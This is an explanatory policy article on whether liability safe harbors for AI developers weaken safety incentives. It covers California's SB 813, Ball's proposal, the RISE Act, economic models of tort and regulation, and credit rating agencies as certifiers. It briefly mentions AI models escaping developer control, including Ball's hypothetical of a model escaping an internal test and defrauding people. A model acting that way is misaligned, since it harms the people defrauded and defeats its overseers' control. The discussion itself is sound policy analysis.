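# Critiques that AI liability safe harbors weaken safety incentives

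## What AI liability safe harbors offer and what critics object to

A liability safe harbor is a rule that protects defendants from some or all liability if they have met stated conditions. In artificial intelligence, the defendant is usually a company that develops models, and the condition is usually a certificate from an outside body, compliance with a technical standard, or publication of certain safety documents. Since 2025, legislators in California, Illinois and the US Congress have introduced bills to create such safe harbors.

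Supporters say that safe harbors give developers protection from some lawsuits in exchange for accepting scrutiny that the law does not otherwise require. Critics reply that the threat of lawsuits is itself a reason to build safe products. They argue that if every certified firm is freed from that threat, firms will do only what certification requires, certifiers will compete by requiring less, and injured people will bear the losses.

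### Tort liability and the degrees of protection

Tort liability is the legal duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others, enforced through private lawsuits. Its most common form is negligence, where someone suing an AI company has to show that the company was less careful than a reasonable company would have been and that this lapse caused the injury. Under strict liability, defendants are liable for harm they cause however careful they were. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) recounts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* how American courts extended strict liability to many manufactured products in the mid-twentieth century. Ball thinks some kind of tort liability almost certainly covers AI developers already, for at least some harms, and expects courts or legislatures to work out the details.

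A legislature can soften liability rules to different degrees. The mildest step is to let compliance with a standard count as evidence of care. The jury hears, for example, that the developer passed an audit and decides how much weight to give it. A rebuttable presumption is stronger because the court accepts a conclusion, such as that the developer took due care, until contrary evidence overturns it. With an affirmative defense, the developer can defeat the claim by proving a certain fact, even if the victim can prove carelessness. Full immunity removes the claim altogether.

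California's SB 813 moved down most of this scale in about eighteen months, from an affirmative defense to mere evidence.

### SB 813 as it stood in March 2025

State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, and the organization Fathom sponsored it. (Ball was a fellow at Fathom when the *Framework* paper came out, though the paper represents only his own views.) Under the version of March 26, 2025, the state's Attorney General would designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, or MROs. Each applicant would have to submit a plan for auditing models and for handling particular dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, and models that act autonomously or escape their developer's control. The plan would also have to cover incident reports and when an updated model would need a new certificate. A designation would last three years.

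The bill rewarded certification with an affirmative defense against any claim for personal injury or property damage, provided the model or application was certified when the harm occurred. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity" in its analysis for the April 29 hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The label is fair because an affirmative defense usually requires a defendant to prove something substantial, but here the defendant had only to show that a certificate existed. Besides developers, end users and companies that bought and used a certified application could also invoke the defense.

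### The committee's objections

Liability ordinarily serves to compensate people injured by others' carelessness and to give everyone a reason to be careful. The committee thought immunity works against both purposes. It agreed that independent experts should check developers' work, but doubted that the state had to offer immunity in return, since developers might want a certificate simply because customers and government buyers would trust it.

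The committee's central complaint was that a certified developer would have little economic reason to do more than the certificate required. Under negligence law, a company has to keep watching for new dangers because a jury may later ask what it knew and what it did about them. A certificate that settles the question in advance removes that pressure while it lasts. The committee predicted a "check-the-box" approach to safety, which it thought especially unsuitable for systems that keep changing after release. It added that no certification process can account for every risk of a complex system in an open-ended environment.

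Deployers, the companies that use someone else's model, would have an even worse incentive. Because the defense excluded only intentional misconduct, a deployer could best protect itself by not learning anything that might later make a harm look intentional. The committee gave the example of a developer that gets a self-driving application certified and sells it to a fleet operator. The operator notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the operator nor the developer. The only consequence stated in the bill is that the certifier might lose its designation.

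The example is powerful, but it depends on two drafting choices that a safe harbor need not make. The bill extends the defense to deployers, and it withholds the defense only for intentional misconduct. An operator that knows of serious defects and carries on looks reckless, so a bill that also withheld protection from reckless conduct would probably let the family sue.

The committee also expected a race to the bottom, in which certifiers lower their standards to win clients from one another. It used the cautious phrase "could arguably" and cited no certifier that had behaved this way. Much of its evidence came from the weakness of the oversight in the bill:

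- The Attorney General had to designate at least one certifier and could not modify any applicant's plan.
- Each certifier would audit its own independence from the AI industry and report the result.
- Revocation was the only penalty, whatever the misconduct.

Fathom had told the committee that perhaps a handful of organizations were qualified to become certifiers, and that it was one of them.

Finally, the committee compared SB 813 with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards against critical harms. The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The committee wrote that SB 1047 would have created a floor, while SB 813 set "a ceiling" because developers had to do only enough to keep their certificates to be held harmless. Taken literally, "ceiling" is too strong, because nothing in SB 813 stopped a developer from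 doing more. The bill also required certifiers to verify "heightened care", which sounds like more than the reasonable care that negligence law requires. Whether the ceiling would have been above or below a developer's existing legal duty therefore depended on how demanding the certifiers were, which the bill left mostly to them.

### Supporters and opponents

The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the affirmative defense was either unnecessary or harmful. A developer that met a certifier's good standards can already tell the court so, and the court can treat those standards as the measure of reasonable care. In the group's view, the defense would therefore make a difference only when the standards are inadequate, and injured people should not lose their claims in those cases.

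That argument assumes that courts can tell the two situations apart, which Ball doubts. Under a liability-first regime, Ball writes, judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first real standards for AI development, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived. A developer that had met a good standard might still face years of litigation or an eccentric verdict. Defenders of safe harbors want to remove that risk, but the Consumer Attorneys give it no weight.

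A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity objected mainly that the defense would let a developer recklessly cut corners under commercial pressure and still escape liability. In the coalition's example, an armed AI drone accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The drone's developer would owe nothing as long as it had not meant to shoot the plane down, even if the Attorney General had already moved against the certifier and the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate. The coalition preferred that the state simply regulate AI developers, as it regulates makers of other dangerous products, without offering them legal protection in exchange for their consent.

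A group of academics and civil society experts wrote in support of the bill, arguing that government agencies struggle to regulate a technology whose future capabilities nobody can forecast, and that independent experts could revise standards faster while still answering to public officials. Their letter, as quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, did not explain why a certified firm should be free of negligence suits. The bill's findings came closer to explaining this. In the early versions preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), they state that lower litigation risk encourages investment and "promotes heightened care", and that certification would set off a "race to the top" because compliance would give firms a market advantage. The committee and the sponsors both expected certifiers and firms to compete, but disagreed about whether competition would raise or lower standards.

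The technology industry also opposed the bill, though it stood to gain from the shield. TechNet, a trade association, wanted California to rely on established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and complained that the certifiers would underrepresent industry. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers, and found terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" too vague. Neither group's quoted objections concerned the effect of immunity on safety.

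### From a defense to a piece of evidence

The committee approved SB 813 by ten votes to none, but only after McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care. The new clause protected only developers, so the fleet operator in the committee's example would have faced an ordinary lawsuit. The presumption was also weak, because any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it would overcome it, and people suing for negligence already have to bring evidence of carelessness. The amendments also required the Attorney General to set minimum requirements for certifiers' plans and write rules on conflicts of interest.

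The presumption did not last either. The legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back on May 23, 2025, and that McNerney amended it again on January 5, 2026. That version dropped the presumption, gave the job of choosing certifiers to a new state commission, and renamed them independent verification organizations, or IVOs. (Official analyses went on reprinting an old cost estimate that refers to the presumption, as late as August 2026, which can mislead a reader about what the bill then contained.)

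After the bill lost its liability shield, it drew the opposite complaint. In the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), TechNet objects that the verification scheme "lacks clear incentives". The objection is reasonable, because if certification is voluntary and offers no liability protection, developers need another reason to seek it. Fathom's answer was that a verified company would gain an advantage over its competitors.

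The June 2026 version of the bill had two tiers of standards, in an attempt to address the worry about ceilings. One tier was for minimum compliance with state law, and an advanced tier was for systems that substantially exceeded it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). Amendments in August removed both tiers and the commission, and left the work to the state's Government Operations Agency. The Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on August 30, and Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026.

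The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, retains no liability protection, whether immunity, affirmative defense or presumption. It directs the agency to set requirements for IVOs by January 1, 2028, but does not require developers to use one. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The law does not create liability solely for failing to comply with a standard. If someone alleges harm from an AI system, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Courts can therefore treat compliance as evidence of care, which is close to what the Consumer Attorneys had claimed courts could do without any statute.

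The Business Software Alliance, the only opponent listed in the final floor analysis, objected even to this clause, arguing that it gave undefined standards a role in litigation and might turn voluntary audits into a practical expectation. The worry makes sense, because if a jury may hear that one developer had an audit, a plaintiff's lawyer will want to ask another developer why it did not. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the final bill. Its argument, that qualified outside evaluators should "check the homework" of AI developers, did not involve a liability shield.

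### Narrower bargains: Ball's proposal, the RISE Act and SB 3444

Other proposals from 2025 offered protection on stricter terms than the first version of SB 813. Ball's plan also relies on private certifiers licensed by a government body, but it covers only harm from someone else's misuse of a model. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, in the U.S. Congress on June 12, 2025. It does not use certifiers, and it protects a developer when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error.

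| Proposal | What earns protection | Harm covered | Conduct with no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | A private certifier's certificate for the model or application | Any personal injury or property damage | Intentional misconduct |
| Ball | A private certifier's approval of the developer, with yearly audits | Tort harm from misuse by others | Reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct |
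| RISE Act | Public documents about the model, kept up to date | Errors during professional services to a client | Recklessness and willful misconduct |

To defend limiting the safe harbor to misuse, Ball compares AI with other technologies that the whole economy relies on. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, but an electricity company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire. Similarly, Ball would leave a developer liable if its own model escaped from an internal test and began defrauding people. The plan excludes self-driving cars and robots, so the committee's fleet example does not apply to it. Ball also suggests milder variants, in which a rebuttable presumption would replace the safe harbor either above some level of damage, such as $500 million, or for every claim. To discourage firms from seeking out lenient certifiers, the government could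 revoke a certifier's license, which would end protection for all its clients.

The critics' main objection still applies when a safe harbor excludes recklessness and gross negligence, because the safe harbor still protects ordinary carelessness, which negligence law exists to discourage. Suppose a certified developer releases a model with safeguards that a reasonable developer would have strengthened, and a criminal uses the model to empty people's bank accounts. If the lapse was ordinary carelessness and the developer had met its certifier's standard, the victims have no tort claim against the developer.

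To qualify for immunity under the RISE Act, a developer must publish two documents before releasing a product. The first is a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limits. The second is a model specification, which includes the instructions and guiding documents that shape the product's behavior. The developer may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justifies each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures. It has to update all these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. A developer that misses this deadline loses immunity only if the missing update itself causes a later harm. The immunity does not cover claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation, or claims about use outside professional work.

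The U.S. Congress text defines an "error" to include false or incomplete output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". The immunity therefore covers some harms that a developer should have foreseen, which are the usual subject of a negligence suit. On the other hand, a model card qualifies only if it is at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, so the standard could rise over time. But that standard applies to the quality of the description, and a developer that candidly publishes poor test results meets it as well as one that publishes excellent results. The hope is that doctors and lawyers, who remain answerable to their clients, will read the documents and avoid the worse product.

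Illinois SB 3444 followed the same model, with published reports in place of a certificate. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, though OpenAI later changed its position, according to the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The Illinois legislature passed a different bill on frontier AI that year, SB 315. It requires developers of the most advanced models to hire outside auditors every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The audit requirement takes effect in 2028 and is the first of its kind in state law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

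### Federal proposals in late 2026

The RISE Act would have taken effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by then. More recent federal proposals keep outside verification but make it compulsory. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal center would license independent verification organizations, and large frontier developers would have to engage one twice a year. The California Assembly committee's summary of the draft describes referrals to the Attorney General for enforcement and lists no protection from lawsuits in exchange for verification.

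*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major bills that members of Congress have put forward to regulate frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law as of December 4, 2026. Unlike a safe harbor, the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would increase developers' liability by making them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

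## What economics and negligence law predict

The critics' main objection is a claim about moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the cost of the harm. A simple inequality captures it. Let c be the yearly cost of a precaution, Δp the fall in the yearly probability of an accident, h the harm from an accident, and r the share of that harm the developer expects to pay. A developer that cares only about money takes the precaution if

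c < r × Δp × h.

In practice r is usually below 1, because some victims never sue, some cannot prove what happened, and some win judgments that the developer cannot pay. Critics stress that a full safe harbor sets r to zero once the developer has met the standard, so any further precaution fails the test, however cheap it is. Defenders stress that the safe harbor also gives the developer a new reason to meet the standard, because doing so eliminates all its expected payments at once. Which effect matters more depends on the size of those payments and the cost of the precautions.

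### A worked example

Suppose a model has a 4% chance each year of causing an accident that does $200 million of harm. Expected harm (the probability times the loss) is then $8 million a year. The developer can take one safety step that costs $1.5 million a year and cuts the probability to 2%, and a second that costs another $1 million a year and cuts it to 1%. Both are worth taking from society's point of view, since the first prevents $4 million of expected harm a year and the second prevents $2 million. Assume strict liability, so the developer owes damages even if it was careful.

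If victims always recover their losses in full, the developer takes both steps. If they recover 30% on average, step one saves the developer only $1.2 million in payments, less than its $1.5 million cost. Both steps together cost $2.5 million and save $1.8 million, so the developer takes neither. If recovery stays at 30% but step one earns full immunity, the developer takes step one because it costs less than the $2.4 million it would otherwise expect to pay victims. It doesn't take step two, which would save it nothing.

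| Victims' recovery without immunity | Immunity for step one? | Steps taken | Expected harm per year | Victims receive per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | Both | $2 million | $2 million |
| 30% | No | Neither | $8 million | $2.4 million |
| 30% | Yes | Step one | $4 million | $0 |
| 100% | Yes | Step one | $4 million | $0 |

The same safe harbor halves expected harm where liability works badly but doubles it where liability works well. Victims lose all compensation in both cases. In the 30% case, they are still better off as a group because their uncompensated losses fall from $5.6 million to $4 million.

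The safe harbor's effect depends on the recovery rate. Below about 19%, the developer expects to lose too little in lawsuits for immunity to be worth earning. Between about 19% and 37.5%, the developer takes step one only because of the safe harbor. From there to 50%, it would have taken step one anyway, so the safe harbor only deprives victims of compensation. Above 50%, the safe harbor leads the developer to skip step two, which it would have taken under liability alone.

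A stricter standard does not always reduce harm, because developers can decline a voluntary safe harbor if complying costs more than the liability they expect to avoid. If immunity requires both steps, a developer facing 30% recovery will decline, since complying costs $2.5 million and it expects to pay $2.4 million if it takes neither step. At 35% recovery it accepts, and expected harm falls to $2 million, as low as under perfect liability.

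Most suits against AI developers would probably allege negligence. Shavell (2005) shows in *Liability for Accidents* that if courts set the standard of care at the socially best level, and firms know what it is, a firm will take exactly that much care, because meeting the standard already frees it from liability. Negligence law therefore also limits how much care a firm has reason to take, and a safe harbor changes who sets that limit and when. The safe harbor has no effect on care if the certifier and the court would set the same standard, but if the court would have required both steps and the certifier requires only the first, the firm will skip the second.

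### Liability and regulation together

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1983), is the standard account of when to rely on lawsuits and when to rely on safety rules. It lists four considerations. Liability has the advantage when firms understand their own risks better than a regulator does. Regulation has the advantage when firms could not pay for the harm they might cause, or when victims might never sue. The fourth consideration, administrative cost, can favor either.

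In a companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), firms differ in how much harm they could do. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the spread across firms. Under liability, a firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, q the probability that the victim sues, and y the firm's assets. The firm pays the harm h or everything it owns, whichever is less. If q is below 1 or h is above y, it takes too little care, though more dangerous firms still tend to take more care than safer ones.

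A regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them, and the best single standard suits a firm of average risk. That standard requires too much precaution from safer firms and too little from more dangerous ones. Adding liability helps because it gives the more dangerous firms a reason to exceed the standard. The regulator can then lower the standard slightly to reduce the excess burden on safer firms. Full immunity for compliance would remove the more dangerous firms' reason to do more than the standard requires.

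Defenders of safe harbors can point to an exception in Shavell's model. If the probability of suit (q) or the injurer's assets (y) are low enough, liability leads no firm to take more care than the standard requires, so regulation alone works as well as regulation plus liability. But regulation in the model is compulsory, and a firm that does not comply cannot operate. A voluntary certificate has to attract firms by offering relief from lawsuits, which is worth little when lawsuits pose so little threat. The exception therefore supports dropping liability for firms under a mandatory standard more than it supports the opt-in schemes in the first AI bills.

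### When firms cannot predict the court

Shavell's firms know what the law expects of them. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, drop that assumption. Their firm chooses its precautions before it knows what a court will later consider reasonable care. It adds precaution until

C′(x) = −A′(x) × R(x) + A(x) × f(x).

The left side is the cost of a little more precaution. On the right, A(x) is the expected accident loss, R(x) is the probability that the court will require more precaution than x, and f(x) measures how likely the court is to set the required level at x. The first term is the saving from fewer accidents, weighted by the probability that the firm will be liable. The second is the saving from a better chance of being found careful, in which case the firm pays nothing.

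If a firm is nearly sure what standard of care a court will apply, a little extra care can greatly change the likely verdict, so the firm takes too much care. If the standard could be almost anything, a little extra care hardly changes the likely verdict, and the firm takes too little. Kolstad and colleagues give car accidents as an example of a settled standard and genetic engineering as an example of an unsettled one. AI development looks much more like genetic engineering did in 1987.

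A known minimum standard always raises precaution in this model. That is useful when firms would otherwise do too little, but wasteful when fear of the courts already makes them do too much. When the standard is useful, the best level for it is generally below the socially best level of care, because the remaining threat of liability makes up the difference. (Ewerhart and Schmitz later showed, in a 1998 comment on the paper, that the proof needs one more mild assumption.)

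Kolstad and colleagues assumed that compliance with a safety standard is not a complete defense, and wrote that no court at the time treated it as one. A minimum standard designed to work alongside lawsuits is set on the assumption that firms will exceed it. If a legislature turned such a standard into a safe harbor by making compliance a complete defense, firms could stop at the minimum. To avoid this, the legislature would have to raise the standard when it granted the immunity.

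### The T.J. Hooper and the freezing of standards

Lawyers have long made a related argument with a case about tugboats. In March 1928, the tugs Montrose and Hooper were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the forecasts that the weather bureau at Arlington broadcast twice a day. The evening forecast would have given them good reason to join four other tows that had already taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. According to the opinion, reproduced in Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, the master of the Montrose said he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard such a report.

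The owner could reply that hardly anyone in the business supplied radios. Only one line did, according to the extract in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York still held the tugs liable. A good receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts, not industries, therefore ultimately decide what care requires. Courts still cite the case, including a federal court in Wisconsin in 2023.

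Suppose a private certifier had inspected tugs in 1927 against a list of the industry's usual equipment, which would not have included a radio. If a certificate had been a complete defense, the court would never have considered whether a careful owner would have bought a radio, and other owners would have had less reason to buy one. The worry about freezing is that practice stays at the level of the list until someone revises it.

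The case is weaker evidence for courts than it first appears. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so Hand did not have to overrule a settled custom, and his famous sentence goes further than the facts required. The ruling also came four years after the storm, and a certifier that revised its list every year might well have added radios sooner. Certifiers' record in other industries can help show whether it would have had an incentive to do so.

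American courts usually treat government standards much like industry custom. New Mexico judges instruct juries in product cases that compliance with such standards is evidence of ordinary care, "but it is not conclusive" (NMOneSource, *Ordinary care; evidence*). Wittlin, in *Evidence of Compliance*, describes this as the longstanding rule on defective product designs. In late 2023 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled that juries in product cases may not hear evidence of compliance, but few states agree. Violating a safety statute, however, usually counts as negligence in itself. The common law therefore treats a safety standard as a minimum, which is the approach that the economic models support.

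Ball notes that many state legislatures have made exceptions, giving a defense to companies whose products won a federal regulator's approval or met its standards, and he credits such reforms with making tort law more predictable. A safe harbor for AI would therefore have some precedent, but it would be unusual to grant one for a private certificate or for publishing documents, where no regulator has approved the product.

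### Weil's objection: nobody knows what to list

Radios already existed in 1928, but the most important precautions in AI may not have been invented yet. For this reason, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil objected in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024) to making developers liable only when they fail to take precautions listed in a statute. Weil argued that no one knows how to build highly reliable frontier systems, so a developer could take every listed precaution and still cause a disaster. Weil would impose strict liability instead, so that developers ask what would make their systems safe rather than what the statute requires.

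In the worked example, suppose nobody has yet thought of step two. Under strict liability with full recovery, discovering it is worth $1 million a year to the developer, because the step would cost $1 million and save $2 million in payments. Under a safe harbor that requires only step one, the discovery is worth nothing, apart from any gain in reputation or sales.

Under negligence, discovering a new precaution also brings a developer no benefit at first, since a court can hardly blame a developer for omitting a precaution that nobody knew of. The discovery might even leave the developer worse off, because courts could require the precaution once it was known. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, accepts that negligence has this weakness. After an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether a lighter car would have been safer for everyone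 else. Weil expects courts to ask likewise whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built the system at all.

Weil's argument is a strong case for strict liability but a weaker one against safe harbors, which would mostly replace negligence suits. Compared with negligence, a safe harbor gives up only the pressure to adopt known precautions that the standard leaves out. That loss could still be large, because techniques in the field change within months.

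In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that granting safe harbors for light measures such as transparency and third-party verification would greatly reduce the incentive to do anything not expressly required. The worked example supports this argument if lawsuits would otherwise be effective, and especially if the required measure does little by itself to prevent accidents. A certifier could meet part of the objection by testing results as well as checking that required steps were taken, for example by hiring people to try to break a model's safeguards. Such tests would reward effective new techniques, but only up to the passing score.

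### Ball's case against tort for misuse

Ball's argument depends on foreseeability as well as the comparison with telephone and electricity companies. Courts generally hold a company responsible only for harms it could reasonably have foreseen, and Ball thinks that limit stops working when the product is intelligence, which people use in everything they do. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and asks whether the person who sells the water should be held responsible for everything the drinkers ever do.

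The electricity analogy is weaker where AI developers can monitor how their models are used. An electricity company cannot tell which customers are using its power for fraud, but AI developers can often see what their customers ask for. Ball's list of desirable safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and resistance to jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards), and Ball says only the developer could take primary responsibility for these tasks. If so, removing the developer's liability for misuse weakens the incentive of the party best placed to prevent some of it. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually cannot monitor use, so the analogy fits them better.

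Ball also points out that platform industries with legal protection are often among the most heavily regulated in the country. This is good evidence that immunity need not leave an industry unregulated, but it supports replacing liability with compulsory regulation. Ball instead proposes a certificate that developers may decline.

The next complaint is that courts are unpredictable. Most tort cases settle or end in dismissal, so few produce precedents, and randomly chosen juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Kolstad and colleagues' model partly supports Ball here, since it shows that an uncertain standard can lead to too little precaution or too much. However, their remedy is to add a clear minimum standard and keep the lawsuits.

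Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give Ball better support. When courts make mistakes, litigation becomes a risk that firms cannot control, and some firms abandon socially beneficial activities. Safety standards based on advance information about each firm's riskiness can then do better than litigation alone. Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that compliance should remove tort liability entirely in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others. This is a respectable economic case for a safe harbor, but it requires someone to measure a firm's riskiness in advance, and Weil doubts anyone can yet do that for advanced AI.

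Ball adds that only about half of the money awarded in tort litigation reaches victims, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs. The federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines delivers an estimated 85%. These figures show that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. They are weaker evidence about deterrence, because a developer that loses in court pays the whole award regardless of who receives it. The vaccine program also gives injured people somewhere else to claim, while a safe harbor with no such fund leaves them without compensation for the harms it covers.

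Finally, lawyers tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If someone had used Manus to cause harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however small its role. This is a real problem, though a plaintiff would still have to prove that Anthropic was careless and that its carelessness contributed to the harm. Contracts can solve some of what remains of the problem. Weil and Arnold would let developers, users and the companies between them divide liability by contract, except for harm to outsiders, who never had a chance to negotiate. Ball's safe harbor would also protect a careless developer from claims by outsiders.

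### Harms too large to pay for

Liability also gives developers too little incentive to prevent harms that exceed their assets, and more careful judges or better lawyers cannot fix this. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only $10 million. It will therefore reject a precaution that costs $20 million a year, even one that would eliminate the risk. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball accepts that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to guard against such extreme risks, and suggests that managers tend to avoid thinking about them.

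A safe harbor may give up little deterrence against catastrophes, but it also gives developers little reason to spend money qualifying for it, because bankruptcy would already protect them from damages they could not pay. In Shavell's model, the remedy is a compulsory standard. Keeping liability alongside that standard never makes the outcome worse in the model, and it still discourages smaller accidents that the developer could pay for. The case for removing liability therefore has to rest on drawbacks of liability that the model leaves out, such as legal fees, mistaken verdicts and abandoned research.

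Weil proposes two fixes that would keep liability in place. One is to award punitive damages after smaller accidents, based on the larger catastrophe that each accident shows was likely. The other is to require insurance coverage that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities, so a developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover a risky model before releasing it. The punitive damages approach depends on a smaller accident happening before the catastrophe, and on a court's estimate of a harm that never occurred.

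The second depends on whether insurers will sell the cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most AI risk now falls under ordinary policies whose premiums don't account for it, and that insurers have begun to exclude it. They think cover worth billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. They expect society-wide catastrophes to require special arrangements, which might include catastrophe bonds, government backing and a mutual insurer owned by the developers.

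Insurance would not work well alongside a broad safe harbor. As Weil and Arnold point out, a company that does not expect to be liable for a harm has no reason to insure against it, and a law requiring it to buy a policy would not fix the problem, because the premium would no longer reflect the risk. The insurer would have few claims to pay and little reason to inspect the model.

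## How private certifiers have behaved

The California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted a race to the bottom among certifiers but gave no example of one. The best-known possible example is the credit rating industry, which gave its highest rating to tens of thousands of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

### Credit rating agencies and mortgage securities

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, on a scale from AAA down to D. Agencies originally sold ratings to investors. In the early 1970s, around the time that cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying, most agencies began charging the issuers of the debt instead. Issuers want high ratings, which lower their borrowing costs, and do not necessarily want accurate ones, as Becker and Milbourn (2011) point out in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*

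Regulations gave issuers a further reason to buy ratings. Some insurers and savings institutions could hold only debt rated BBB or better, and the capital that banks and insurers had to set aside depended on the ratings of their assets. An issuer would therefore pay for a high rating even if no investor believed it. Similarly, a safe-harbor certificate is valuable to a developer whether or not the certifier's tests are any good, because it gives the developer immunity.

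Issuers of mortgage securities could also shop for ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated nearly every public corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the company paid, so a company could not avoid a bad grade by refusing to hire them. But the agencies had too little public information to rate mortgage securities without the issuer's help, so a bank could withhold the details from an agency it expected to be strict. AI developers have similar control, since a certifier cannot examine an unreleased model or internal safety practices without the developer's cooperation.

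In *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides* (2010), the chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission said that Moody's gave AAA ratings to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006, and that 83% of them were later downgraded. Moody's gave that rating to more than 30 mortgage securities every working day that year. At the time of the hearing, only four American corporations had a AAA rating. Moody's revenue from rating complex financial products grew by 523% between 1998 and 2007.

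The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings and a "relentless drive for market share". It also blamed flawed computer models, a lack of staff and other resources, and the absence of meaningful public oversight. Bad incentives were only part of the problem, and an honest certifier with a bad model could have made many of the same mistakes.

Downgrades also overstate how much investors lost. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* summarizes a study by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig of mortgage securities not backed by government-sponsored companies. Total losses through 2013 were less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of the securities' value before the crisis, and AAA securities built from subprime loans did comparatively well. This weakens the claim that bad ratings of mortgage securities caused the crisis, but it does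 less to defend the ratings themselves, because a grade that determines how much capital a bank must hold is supposed to keep a stable meaning.

### Whether competition lowered standards

The mortgage episode does not show that competition caused the certifiers to fail. Becker and Milbourn tested the effect of competition using corporate bonds. Fitch, long a distant third to Moody's and S&P, issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could check whether Moody's and S&P behaved differently where Fitch had become a stronger rival.

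They found that as Fitch's share grew, the older agencies' ratings rose and became less closely related to the bonds' market yields. The ratings also predicted default less well. Firms that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

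Fitch might have expanded fastest in industries where ratings were changing for some other reason, so Becker and Milbourn controlled for lasting differences between industries and for changes common to all industries in a given year. They also ran a test that used only the part of Fitch's growth that its 1995 market shares would have predicted. Their preferred explanation is that competition reduces the future profits an agency can expect, so the agency has less to lose if an inaccurate rating damages its reputation.

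The result is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) reexamined the corporate bond market with a different correction for unobserved industry differences and found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels. Evidence on government bonds is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that ratings from Moody's and S&P were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

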